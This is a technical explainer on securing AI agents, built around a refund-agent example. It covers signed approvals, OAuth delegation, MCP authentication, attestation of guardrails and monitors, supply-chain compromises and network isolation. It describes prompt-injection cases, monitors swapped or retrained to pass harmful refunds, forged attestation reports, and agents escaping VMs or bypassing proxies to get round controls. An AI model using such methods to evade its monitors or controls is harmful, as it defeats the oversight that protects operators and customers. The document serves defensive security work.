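Regular replacement (rotation) limits how long a copied key stays useful. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a maximum of 30 days for a signing key that a cloud provider uses for several customers, three months for a key that serves one customer, and a year for a system on an organisation's own premises. Microsoft's key had been valid for about seven years. The draft also recommends automating rotation and accepting both the old and new keys for a while. Without this overlap, a replacement can break connections and give staff a reason to stop rotating keys, as happened at Microsoft. Receivers have to drop the old key when the overlap ends, and any later attempt to use it can trigger an alarm.

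Using separate issuers limits what someone can forge with a stolen key. The shop could have one issuer for its AI agents and another for its safety layer, with a gateway that accepts approvals only from programs certified by the second. Someone who stole the first issuer's key could then pose as any agent but could not approve a refund. This separation is worth testing, because Microsoft also had separate consumer and business keys, but the receiving software ignored the difference. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends limiting keys to individual customers where possible and using the same checking software across all of a provider's services.

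The review also recommends a defence that works even when a forged token has a valid signature. The issuer records every token it creates, and receivers reject any token that is missing from the record. Google redesigned its identity system to rely on such records as far as possible. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that central records have historically performed poorly in large, decentralised systems. An organisation with a few dozen components is probably small enough to check certificates this way, provided that an attacker who gained access to the signing key could not also add entries to the record.

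### Where mutual TLS stops

Even with a secure issuer, mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. Messages often pass through programs in between, such as a load balancer, which spreads requests across several machines. As Kasselman and colleagues explain, these programs often end one TLS connection and start another. Suppose the approval service sends its approval of the £4,800 refund through a load balancer. The approval service proves its identity to the load balancer, which then proves its own identity to the gateway. The gateway can verify that the approval came from the load balancer, but it has to rely on the load balancer to report correctly that the approval service sent it.

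## How does a command or approval stay genuine in transit?

The load balancer has to decrypt an approval to forward it. An attacker who controlled it could therefore change the approval as well as misreport the sender, for example by raising £4,800 to £48,000. The attacker could also resend a saved copy the next day, or attach the approval to a call to another tool, such as one that changes a supplier's bank details. TLS would not detect any of this, because both connections would still be working correctly.

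To keep an approval genuine in transit, the approval service should sign the approval itself. The signature travels with the message, so the gateway can check it without trusting any component in between.

### A signed approval, field by field

A signature protects only the text it covers. If the approval service signed just the words "refund approved", an attacker could attach that signed approval to any refund. The signed message has to identify one call completely and include limits on its use.

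The service first writes the call's arguments (here the order number, the amount and the account to pay) in a canonical form, so that the same values always produce the same bytes. Otherwise one program might write 4800 and another 4800.00, and the hashes would differ although the refund was the same. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, adds that the receiver must never treat two different instructions as the same encoded object. The service then hashes the arguments and signs the hash together with the other fields.

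| Field | Example | Attack it stops | What the gateway checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve | A plugin reports a rejection as an approval. | The decision is "approve". |
| Caller | Customer-service agent, copy 12 | Another agent uses the approval. | The same program made the call. |
| Tool | Payment tool, refund | The approval releases a call to a different tool. | The waiting call is for this tool and operation. |
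| Hash of the arguments | Hash of order 7731, £4,800, original card | Someone changes the amount, order or account. | The hash matches the arguments that the gateway is about to send. |
| Policy version | Version 41 | Someone substitutes older, looser rules. | Version 41 is still in force. |
| Nonce | A random value from the gateway's request | Someone sends the approval twice. | The gateway issued this value for this call and has not yet accepted it. |
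| Expiry | 14:35 | Someone holds the approval back and uses it later. | The time has not passed on the gateway's own clock. |
| Signature | Made with the approval service's private key | Someone forges the message or edits a field. | The signature is valid for all the fields, and the key belongs to the approval service. |

The signature on an approval should also cover the policy version, which is easy to leave out. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) signs an identifier for the policy together with the arguments, so that nobody can substitute another policy without invalidating the signature. The version also matters when the rules change legitimately. If the shop decides at noon that refunds above £3,000 need two supervisors, one supervisor's approval from 11:55 should no longer release a £4,800 refund.

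The nonce check can fail if the shop runs several copies of its gateway. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, warns that copies without a shared record of used nonces will accept replays. The gateway should also check the nonce and mark it as used in a single step, or two identical approvals arriving together might both pass. It can delete a nonce from its record only after the approval has expired.

*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, uses up a one-time permit even if the tool then fails. The supervisor has to approve the refund again before a retry, which is inconvenient but guards against paying twice, since a payment tool that reports a timeout may already have paid.

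Commands to stop and resume need the same protection. An attacker who replayed last week's "resume" could restart an agent the shop had just stopped. Signatures do not prevent an intermediary from discarding a stop command.

### Approving exactly what the person saw

In the design so far, the gateway relies on the approval service to report the supervisor's decision correctly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a stricter design in which the approver's own device signs the approval. The design follows a European rule for online payments that requires the payer's authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code.

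Applied to the refund, their design works like this:

1. The gateway stores the complete call and hashes it.
2. Trusted code creates the approval screen from the stored call. If the agent adds an explanation, it appears in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The supervisor approves with a passkey, a private key on the supervisor's phone. The passkey signs a value that commits to the hash.
4. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored call.

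The agent never resubmits the call, so it cannot change it after approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) similarly saves a snapshot of the call and resumes from it. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten programs that run agents. In four of the eight where they could assess this protection, something could still change the action after approval. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

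The screen has to be trustworthy because a passkey signs a value without displaying it. If the agent controlled the screen, it could show the supervisor a £48 refund while the phone signed the hash of a £4,800 refund. The signature would be valid even though the supervisor had agreed to only £48.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a request to email a report to the user's boss. A compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. Fifteen current language models acted as approvers, and all of them approved the email when they saw only the agent's description but refused it when they saw a screen generated from the actual call. Across all attacks in the experiment, this screen raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

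The design also stopped every substituted or replayed call in 27,108 scripted trials. But the researchers were testing their own system, and none of the approvers were people. Attacks that flooded a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Approving on a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over using a trusted screen on the agent's own machine, although an attacker who took over that machine could presumably falsify the screen.

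### Passing on part of a user's authority

When an agent acts for a person, the tool needs to identify both the person and the agent. If the agent used an employee's login token, the tool could not distinguish the agent from the employee, and the agent would have all of the employee's permissions.

OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, can keep the employee's identity separate from the agent's. The agent sends the employee's token and its own credential to the authorization server, which returns a new token that names the employee as the user and the agent as the current actor.

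Two restrictions make such a token less useful to a thief. First, the token can name a single recipient, so the payment tool rejects a token meant for the invoice tool. Second, the token can be tied to a key. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone with a copy. A key-bound token contains a fingerprint of a public key, and the caller must prove that it holds the matching private key, through mutual TLS or a short signed proof. The standard signed proof covers a request's web address and time but not its arguments, so the arguments need a separate signature.

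Suppose Maya, who works in customer support, asks the agent to deal with a complaint, and the agent starts a sub-agent to read the invoice.

1. Maya logs in. Maya may read invoices, refund up to £500 and change customers' addresses.
2. The agent exchanges Maya's token and its own credential for a new token. The new token names Maya and the agent, and allows only invoices and refunds up to £500, because the shop does not let the agent change addresses.
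3. The sub-agent exchanges that token and its own credential for a narrower one. This token names Maya as the user, the sub-agent as the current actor and the first agent as an earlier actor. It allows only the reading of invoices, and works only at the invoice tool and with the sub-agent's key.
4. The invoice tool checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, whom it is for, what it allows and whether the caller holds the key. It then returns the invoice.

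If the invoice contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, the sub-agent may try to follow it but has no token that the payment tool would accept.

Rajagopalan and Rao calculate permissions at each step as the overlap between what the delegator grants and what the delegate may do, so permissions can only narrow as tasks are delegated. But approval requirements must accumulate. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), if any agent on the path needs a human's approval for an action, every agent on the path needs it. An agent therefore can't avoid the supervisor's approval by passing a £4,800 refund to a sub-agent with looser rules.

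OAuth token exchange does not guarantee this narrowing by itself, because the authorization server decides what each new token allows. Under the standard, recipients should base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the server gave the sub-agent too much authority, the invoice tool would probably not detect it.

### How MCP handles authentication

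MCP is the standard that links agents to tools. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version dates from July 2026.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes an OAuth procedure for tools that agents reach over the web, while tools that run as local programs take credentials from their environment. On the web, a server that requires authorization rejects any request without a token. It also sends the client, the program that connects the agent to the server, a pointer to the details of its authorization server, where the user logs in and consents. The client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and if the reply identifies its issuer, the client must check that the issuer is the expected authorization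 server. The client then sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must reject any token issued for a different server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing a client's token to another service. If the invoice tool needs data from an accounting service, it must obtain a separate token. This prevents a token from spreading beyond its intended recipient. However, the separate token might name only the invoice tool, so it would not show the accounting service that the request came from Maya. Token exchange is one way to preserve both names.

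The July version also changes what servers have to check. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions. Servers that need to keep state between calls issue a reference to it, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. A server should check that the reference belongs to the user named in the token, because a manipulated model could supply someone else's. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, an unofficial summary from before the release, adds that each request names its tool in a header, and that servers reject requests whose header and body don't match. Without that check, a gateway that read only the header could approve one tool while the server ran another.

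*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found larger gaps in the 2024 specification, which relied on the security of the connection and had no authentication, integrity check or replay protection for individual messages. Servers could also claim any capability without proof. A feature called Sampling let a server send a prompt to the agent's model, and none of the three applications examined showed users that the text came from a server. The July version deprecates Sampling, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project.

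The July authorization rules still use bearer tokens, which do not cover a call's arguments. As with the load balancer, an intermediary that decrypts a request can therefore change a refund amount without invalidating the token.

In May 2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified about 7,973 live MCP servers and found that 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, though some of these may offer only public information. It also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The study predates the July version, which can help only where operators adopt it and turn on authorization.

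### Four proposed remedies

Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. It adds an authentication code, a timestamp and a nonce to each message, requires servers to prove their capabilities with certificates, and prompts the user before data moves from one server to another.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the context of each tool call. The call carries the chain of delegation from the user to the current agent, a risk level and the sensitivity of the data, and a policy engine evaluates all of these. The paper's example call has a timestamp but no nonce or signature, so it apparently relies on the connection for protection in transit, although the tool's response is signed.

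In Authenticated Workflows, every caller signs its calls and every recipient verifies them before acting. Messages carry sequence numbers, and a recipient rejects any message whose number is not higher than the last one it processed. This takes less memory than storing a list of nonces, but the recipient would presumably reject a legitimate message that arrived out of order.

Kodathala's aiAuthZ authenticates the user's messages to the agent, not the agent's tool calls. Each message carries a code that covers the user, the session, a hash of the text, a nonce and the time. By default, the gateway accepts the message only within 300 seconds of that time. Every later tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies that user's permissions, so text that merely claims to come from the owner gives an attacker no authority.

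| Remedy | Test | Attacks stopped | Legitimate work blocked | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot's AttestMCP | 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three models | Attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4% | Task completion fell from 94.2% to 87.4% | Median of 8.3 ms per message, or 2.4 ms with stored certificate checks |
| Hou and colleagues' SMCP | Worked examples and a list of risks with matching controls | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
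| Rajagopalan and Rao's Authenticated Workflows | 174 cases based on 11 attack patterns | All | None reported | Under 1 ms for a local tool call, without AI-based checks |
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | 15 models on up to eight scenarios, plus a banking benchmark with two models | All dangerous calls in both tests | One legitimate payment to a new payee | At most 0.03 ms per decision |

All three measured systems were tested by their own designers, and Rajagopalan works for a security company, MACAW Security. The success rates are not comparable, because each team chose different attacks. They are also weak evidence about signatures, because other parts of each system stopped most of the attacks.

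In Authenticated Workflows, for example, policy rules stopped ten of the 11 attack patterns. The 174 cases are 18 variants of these patterns repeated across frameworks, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about everyday work. The verification code also runs inside the application's process by default, and the design assumes an attacker cannot corrupt it there. If an attacker did bypass it, the recipient would still check the call independently.

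The main aiAuthZ test has a similar limitation. Models attempted a dangerous call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario, and the gateway refused them all. But Kodathala had given the caller a role barred from using those tools, and acknowledges that the refusals follow directly from that rule. In the banking test, a list of known payees stopped all seven attacker-directed calls. It also blocked the legitimate payment, which reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models.

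Kodathala reconstructed nine cases from a published study of agent failures. A policy that checked only a call's arguments stopped four, while the full system stopped all nine. In the five that the policy missed, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner was allowed to use. A system had to verify who was making the request to refuse the impostor without also refusing the owner.

The AttestMCP results are harder to interpret because the low attack rate and the high task completion rate may come from different settings. According to the paper, the system asks users before data crosses between servers, and 87.4% of tasks were completed in that setting. In the same comparison, however, 31.7% of attacks succeeded in that setting. Banning all such transfers reduced successful attacks to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. The final results give 8.7% for attacks across servers, which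 is the figure for the complete ban. The experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4o, and assumed that users would read each permission request carefully.

AttestMCP's replay protection could be inadequate for a busy server. The client stores 1,000 nonces per server, and messages remain valid for 30 seconds. If a server sent more than about 33 messages a second, the client would have to discard some nonces while their messages were still valid.

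AttestMCP and aiAuthZ both use message authentication codes instead of digital signatures. Kodathala concedes that aiAuthZ's record would therefore not convince an outsider who distrusted the operator. Signatures avoid this problem, and they are fast enough that speed is not a good reason to leave tool calls unsigned. Rajagopalan and Rao measured about 0.1 ms to create a signature and slightly less to check it, while the model calls in Kodathala's tests took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds.

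### A valid signature on a harmful request

Suppose a customer invents a fault in a £4,800 order, and the agent accepts the claim and requests the refund. The supervisor sees the correct amount and account, and the phone signs the correct hash, so every check passes and the shop loses the money.

A signed instruction helps most when it is narrow. In 240 attack trials by Chepuri and Srivastava, models planning a robot's actions followed an injected change to their task 109 times. The authorization gate rejected all 109 resulting actions because they went beyond the signed task. But the researchers stress that a signature does not prove a task is safe or correctly written, and that someone can still misuse a task that is too broad.

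Even a narrow approval may not cover every effect of an action. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested a token that tied approvals for the coding agent Claude Code to a particular agent, session and set of arguments. The token stopped another agent from reusing an approval and prevented reuse in a simulated later session, but it made no significant difference when an approved command had side effects. In nine of 20 runs without the token, an approved command to save a code change also saved an unrelated edit, because the project ran a script automatically. The shop could have the same problem if its payment tool automatically added a goodwill credit to every refund. The arguments would match the approval, but the customer would receive more than the supervisor had agreed to.

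## How can anyone tell that the approved guardrail is the one running?

A signature on the approval does not cover the payment tool's own code, which would issue an automatic goodwill credit. The safety layer's checks, often called guardrails, have the same weakness. If SPIRE's registry identified the monitor only by its user account and file path, a different program put in place of the file at that path would receive the monitor's certificate and pass every mutual TLS handshake.

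An attacker could change three things while the guardrail still presents a valid identity. A new build of the gateway might skip the approval check for one account. The attacker might replace the monitor's weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's answers, with those of a retrained copy that rates certain refunds as harmless. Or the policy file might set a looser approval threshold.

### From reviewed source to running program

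To detect such changes, the shop needs evidence that links the running program to the source code that someone approved. It can build up this evidence in six steps:

1. A second developer reviews each change to the gateway's source code. A hash identifies the approved version.
2. A build service turns that version into a program. It signs the program's hash together with a record of origin (provenance), which names the source version and the build service.
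3. The people responsible for the rules sign the policy file. The shop also signs a hash of the monitor's weights.
4. Before a machine starts the gateway, an admission check verifies the signatures, the record of origin and the hashes, and refuses anything that is not on the approved list.
5. During start-up, the hardware records a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loads.
6. While the gateway runs, the shop keeps checking it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a guide to protecting AI systems, recommends tools that check configurations, dependencies and behaviour at run time.

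Each step has a gap that the others may not close. The build service will sign a backdoor that the reviewer missed. The admission check examines a file, so it cannot detect changes that an attacker later makes to the program in memory.

### Two compromised packages

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from applications to many companies' AI models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. The attackers had apparently uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code was clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

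*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the theft of the publishing credentials to a compromised security scanner, Trivy. LiteLLM's build system did not pin the scanner to a known version, and ran it in the same environment as its other steps, where the publishing credentials were stored as fixed secrets.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time is more plausible, because at LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installs a week, there would be at most about 80,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The discovery was partly luck, because a bug in the malicious code crashed a machine, according to the security company Trend Micro.

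LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and brought in outside investigators. It then began to separate testing, scanning and publishing, adopt short-lived publishing credentials, and sign the packaged versions of its gateway. Customers who used the official packaged gateway were not affected because it pinned its dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs are unpinned and fetch the latest version.

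PyPI recommends using lock files, which record a hash for every package, and waiting perhaps three days before installing new releases. Waiting gives others time to find malware but also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises exempting urgent ones. Signatures would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages only if the signing key had been out of the attackers' reach. If LiteLLM had stored the key with its publishing credentials, the attackers could have signed the packages too.

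In the second case, the publisher was the attacker. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a tool server that let agents send email, was secretly copying every message to an outside address. The publisher had released 15 harmless versions before adding the one line of code that did this. Postmark, the email company whose name the package used, says it was not involved and had never published an MCP server on npm, the JavaScript repository that hosted the package.

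Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and calls the figures a guess. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and a first upload on 15 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates from 26 September, so the package was apparently exposed less than two weeks after its first upload.

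The publisher deleted the package from npm, but installed copies kept running. Koi and Postmark told users to remove it and replace any credentials they had sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records another npm package that impersonated an official MCP server, this time for a database.

The malicious version came from the same publisher as the harmless ones, so checking the publisher would not have caught it. The shop would have been safer if it had confirmed with Postmark that the package was official, or had stayed on a reviewed version until someone had read the changes.

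### Two signatures on a policy change

Requiring two people to approve each policy change, the defence against a malicious key holder, is known as dual control. Suppose an employee proposes version 42 of the shop's policy, which raises the approval threshold from £500 to £700:

1. Two other people each review the differences between versions 41 and 42.
2. Each signs the hash of the new file with a private key that nobody else holds.
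3. The gateway checks that both signatures are valid and that they come from two different people on its list of policy approvers.
4. The gateway also checks that the version number is higher than the current one. Otherwise an attacker could restore an old, looser policy whose signatures were still valid.

The list of approvers needs the same protection, because anyone who could add two names to it could approve any policy. The shop may also need to act quickly in an emergency, so it could let one person tighten a rule but still require two people for any change that loosens the policy.

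PyPI recommends a related safeguard for publishing software, in which each release waits for a review from a GitHub account. If the same person can start and review the release, this adds a step but doesn't provide dual control. Even two separate approvers can collude, or the second can approve the release without reading it.

Signing the policy also doesn't prove that the gateway obeys it. Goujon claims that every action will carry a verified authorization, but only if a correct enforcement point covers every route to an action, the keys are intact, and the action carried out is the one that was verified. An altered gateway would violate the first condition, no matter how many people had signed the policy.

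### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets one machine check what software another has loaded. The evidence has to come from hardware, because altered software could report a false hash of itself.

A security chip such as a TPM gathers this evidence as a machine starts. Each piece of start-up software hashes the next one before running it. The chip then combines that hash with the value already in one of its registers:

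new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component)

Here "+" means joining the two values end to end. Software cannot write a chosen value into the register, so the final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded.

A TPM records what a machine loaded, but does not protect a running program from whoever controls the operating system. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that adds this protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs the chip, such as a cloud provider, from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. A common form is the confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the cloud provider's software never has.

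If the shop ran its monitor in a confidential virtual machine, it could keep the monitor's private key in a separate key service until the machine passed these checks:

1. The key service, acting as the verifier, sends a new nonce.
2. The hardware puts the nonce and its measurements of the loaded software into a report, and signs the report with a key that the chip protects.
3. The verifier checks the signature, traces the signing key to the chip's manufacturer and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked it. It also checks the nonce, so that a report from before an attack cannot pass.
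4. The verifier compares the measurements with its list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the key service releases the monitor's private key.

An altered monitor might still start, but it could not prove to the gateway that it was the approved monitor. The report should also include a temporary public key from the virtual machine, so that the key service can encrypt its reply in a form only that machine can read. Otherwise an attacker could forward a genuine report from an unaltered machine and receive the private key.

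A monitor that runs on a GPU needs a second report, from the GPU itself. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's GPUs sign measurements of themselves and how the verifier compares these with the reference values Nvidia publishes for the driver and firmware.

Schambach and colleagues also point out that attesting only the virtual machine leaves a gap, because a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside an attested machine and read its data. EnclaveX therefore measures the running application separately and releases secrets only to that application. It turns off the operating system's functions for copying memory as well.

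*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a passed check as evidence that a system was launched with approved software in a genuine TEE. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, how current the reference list is, and trust in the manufacturer. If the gateway downloads its policy after start-up, the report does not cover the policy unless the gateway measures it too.

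The shop can repeat attestation each time the monitor's certificate expires. A machine that restarted with altered software would then lose its identity within hours. Repeated attestation might not expose a change made only in memory, because the start-up measurements would stay the same.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

Attestation can also cover a single response. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where an agent's developer advertises a guardrail but may skip or alter it. Its method puts an open-source guardrail and the code that enforces it in a TEE, then loads the developer's private agent. For each response, the TEE signs a report containing the guardrail code's measurement and a hash of the user's request and the answer.

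The check detected an altered guardrail in all ten trials, and an altered report or response in all 100 trials of each. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent take 25% to 38% longer. The required cloud machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because the TEE had to hold the whole system in memory.

Jin and colleagues stress that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. One guardrail they tested, the safety model Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The guardrail also has to be public, so a malicious developer can study it and find ways around it. Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that called the model but not the model's weights. A company that rents its monitor from a vendor would have the same problem unless the vendor's machines also provided attestation.

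### What confidential computing costs

Confidential mode slows AI models down, but measurements differ greatly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a throughput loss of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200 GPUs. On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), by a team at Mozilla, found that an H100 would need 18% to 21% more capacity to match normal throughput. Schambach and colleagues reported an overhead on an H200 of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64.

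Differences in software explain part of this range. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode barely slows a GPU's calculations but raises the time for each command sent to it from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step of text generation, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands and sent them as one, the slowdown fell to 4%. With standard software, they measured losses of 30% to 40%. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, although their tests changed only the confidential settings between paired runs.

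The shop's monitor might not achieve the lowest overhead. It reads long conversations and returns short verdicts, and Asad and Grunseid list long inputs with short outputs among the high-overhead workloads. Much of that overhead comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so a monitor small enough for one GPU should have less. The gateway and policy engine do not need a GPU.

### Physical attacks and the trust that remains

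In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on confidential-computing hardware, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only against an older type of memory. TEE.fail also defeated the latest protections from Intel and AMD, which allowed it to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs.

These attacks undermine attestation because they can expose the keys that sign its reports. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, which builds on this hardware. The TEE.fail researchers forged a report with meaningless measurements, and it passed Intel's standard verification at the highest level of trust.

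The manufacturers do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. The Ritual essay reports that Intel takes the same position and adds that a software update could not repair the affected chips.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that, without physical access, extracts a root secret from the first generation of AMD processors with this protection. On those chips, a report that the firmware is fully up to date is no longer reliable.

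On chips without a known software flaw, attestation is still good at detecting many ordinary threats, such as someone deploying the wrong version or a remote intruder replacing the monitor before a restart. It offers much less protection against the machine's owner or an insider at the data centre. The Ritual essay argues that attestation should be separated from custody, meaning who physically controls the hardware. An attestation report can identify the software and the type of chip without showing whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's workshop.

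An attacker might therefore forge a report for the shop's monitor with a key from a different chip. The shop can make this harder by accepting reports only from machines it has registered. Intel has also published a method for data-centre operators to sign a statement that they control a particular machine, but according to the essay, the tools for it had not yet been released.

The essay also suggests running the same work with several operators and comparing the results as a defence. This suits the policy engine, which should give the same verdict every time. If the gateway required matching verdicts from engines at two cloud providers, an attacker would have to compromise both to get a forbidden refund approved. A monitor built on a language model may give different answers to the same input, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of tampering.

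### Admitting a tool server

The shop cannot usually measure the software on another company's tool server. A TLS certificate shows only that the agent has reached the right address, and OAuth shows that the user may use the server. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an addition to MCP that checks whether the organisation has approved the server as a source of tools:

1. The server publishes a short signed document with its identity, its publisher, its version and the most sensitive level of data it may handle. The document can also list the addresses at which it is valid.
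2. Before the first tool call, the host, meaning the program that runs the agent, looks up the signing key in its own list of trusted signers. It checks that the key has not expired and that its owner may vouch for that level of data.
3. The host verifies the signature, the level and the address. In strict mode it refuses a server that fails any check, while in open mode it only warns.
4. The host compares each call with a list of permitted tools for that server. For Gmail, the list might include searching messages and creating drafts but not deleting a mailbox.

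The host locks its list of trusted signers after start-up, so a manipulated agent cannot add a signer. But the scheme works only if servers publish the document, and Google's servers do not. For Gmail, Metere's own product instead relies on a signed local connector and its list of permitted tools.

All 48 of the software's automated tests passed. Metere also had a small language model generate attacks, which yielded 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on the list and 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected all of them. That was to be expected, because the host accepts only exact names and the model had no trusted signing key. The automated tests, whose attacks a language model had also written, were more useful because they exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to the server's address. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the software.

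The proposal does not detect a tool that changes after approval. Metere leaves this to a separate monitor, which would save the first description it receives for each tool and compare later ones with it. The signed document has no expiry date of its own, and the system has no online way to revoke a compromised signing key.

Even that monitor would probably have missed the postmark-mcp attack, because the publisher could change what the server did with an email without changing the tool's name or description. The request would also have looked normal at a gateway between the agent and the server, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. To catch the copy, the shop would have needed to inspect the traffic leaving the tool server.

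## How does network isolation stop an agent from going around its controls?

The gateway can enforce the shop's rules only if the agent has no other route to the payment provider. The network must therefore let the agent connect only to the gateway, so that the check is always invoked, as Anderson requires.

Many agents can connect to outside networks by routes that bypass their controls. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both systems tested let agents run any code, with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and open outgoing connections. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only one paper on controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves an environment.

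### Six layers around the refund agent

The shop could isolate its agent in six layers. Each one should limit the damage if the layer above it in the table fails.

| Layer | What it does | What it still protects if the layer above fails |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandbox | The agent, and any code it writes, runs in a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. | This is the first layer. It protects the host machine if an attacker controls the agent. |
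| Egress blocked by default | A firewall on the host drops every outgoing connection that no rule permits. | An attacker with full control inside the virtual machine still cannot connect to the internet. |
| One permitted route | The agent can connect only to the gateway, and the shop's tools accept calls only from the gateway. | If a faulty rule opens the firewall, the payment tool still rejects the agent's direct calls. |
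| Credentials outside the sandbox | The gateway holds the payment key and adds it to a call after the checks. | If the agent reaches the payment provider directly, it has no key to pay with. |
| Separate network for policy and logs | The policy engine, approval service and log collector are on a network that the sandbox cannot reach. | If the agent obtains a payment key, it still cannot raise the £500 threshold or delete earlier records. |
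| Second firewall | The cloud network applies its own egress rules, which only a separate administrator account can change. | If an attacker takes over the host or the policy network, traffic can still leave only for a few approved addresses. |

The strength of the first layer depends on the kind of sandbox. A container hides other programs and files from the agent but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the agent escape. The Stack, a technology news site, describes two stronger options. gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, intercepts many of a program's requests before they reach the host's kernel. A micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine, gives each sandbox its own kernel and uses hardware to separate it from the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs every agent job in its own micro-VM and connects it to the outside only through channels that the host allows.

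Virtual machines can fail too. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded, after testing the model GPT-5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even a virtual display adds code that such an agent can exploit. The shop should therefore remove the display and every other virtual device the refund agent doesn't need.

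The firewall's location also matters, because an agent that gains administrator rights inside its virtual machine can delete any rules enforced there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists six isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork, an agent that runs on the user's desktop. Only the two that operate outside the virtual machine's kernel would survive such a takeover. The first firewall in the table is therefore on the host. An agent that escaped onto the host could change that firewall too, so the shop needs a second one elsewhere. The two should have separate configurations, or one mistake could open both.

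An agent can bypass a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others, if programs that ignore the proxy can still connect directly. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, uses a firewall rule to reject all traffic that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, gives each sandbox a proxy tied to that sandbox's identity. On Linux, the sandbox must also present its own random token, so one agent cannot use another agent's proxy and the permissions that go with it.

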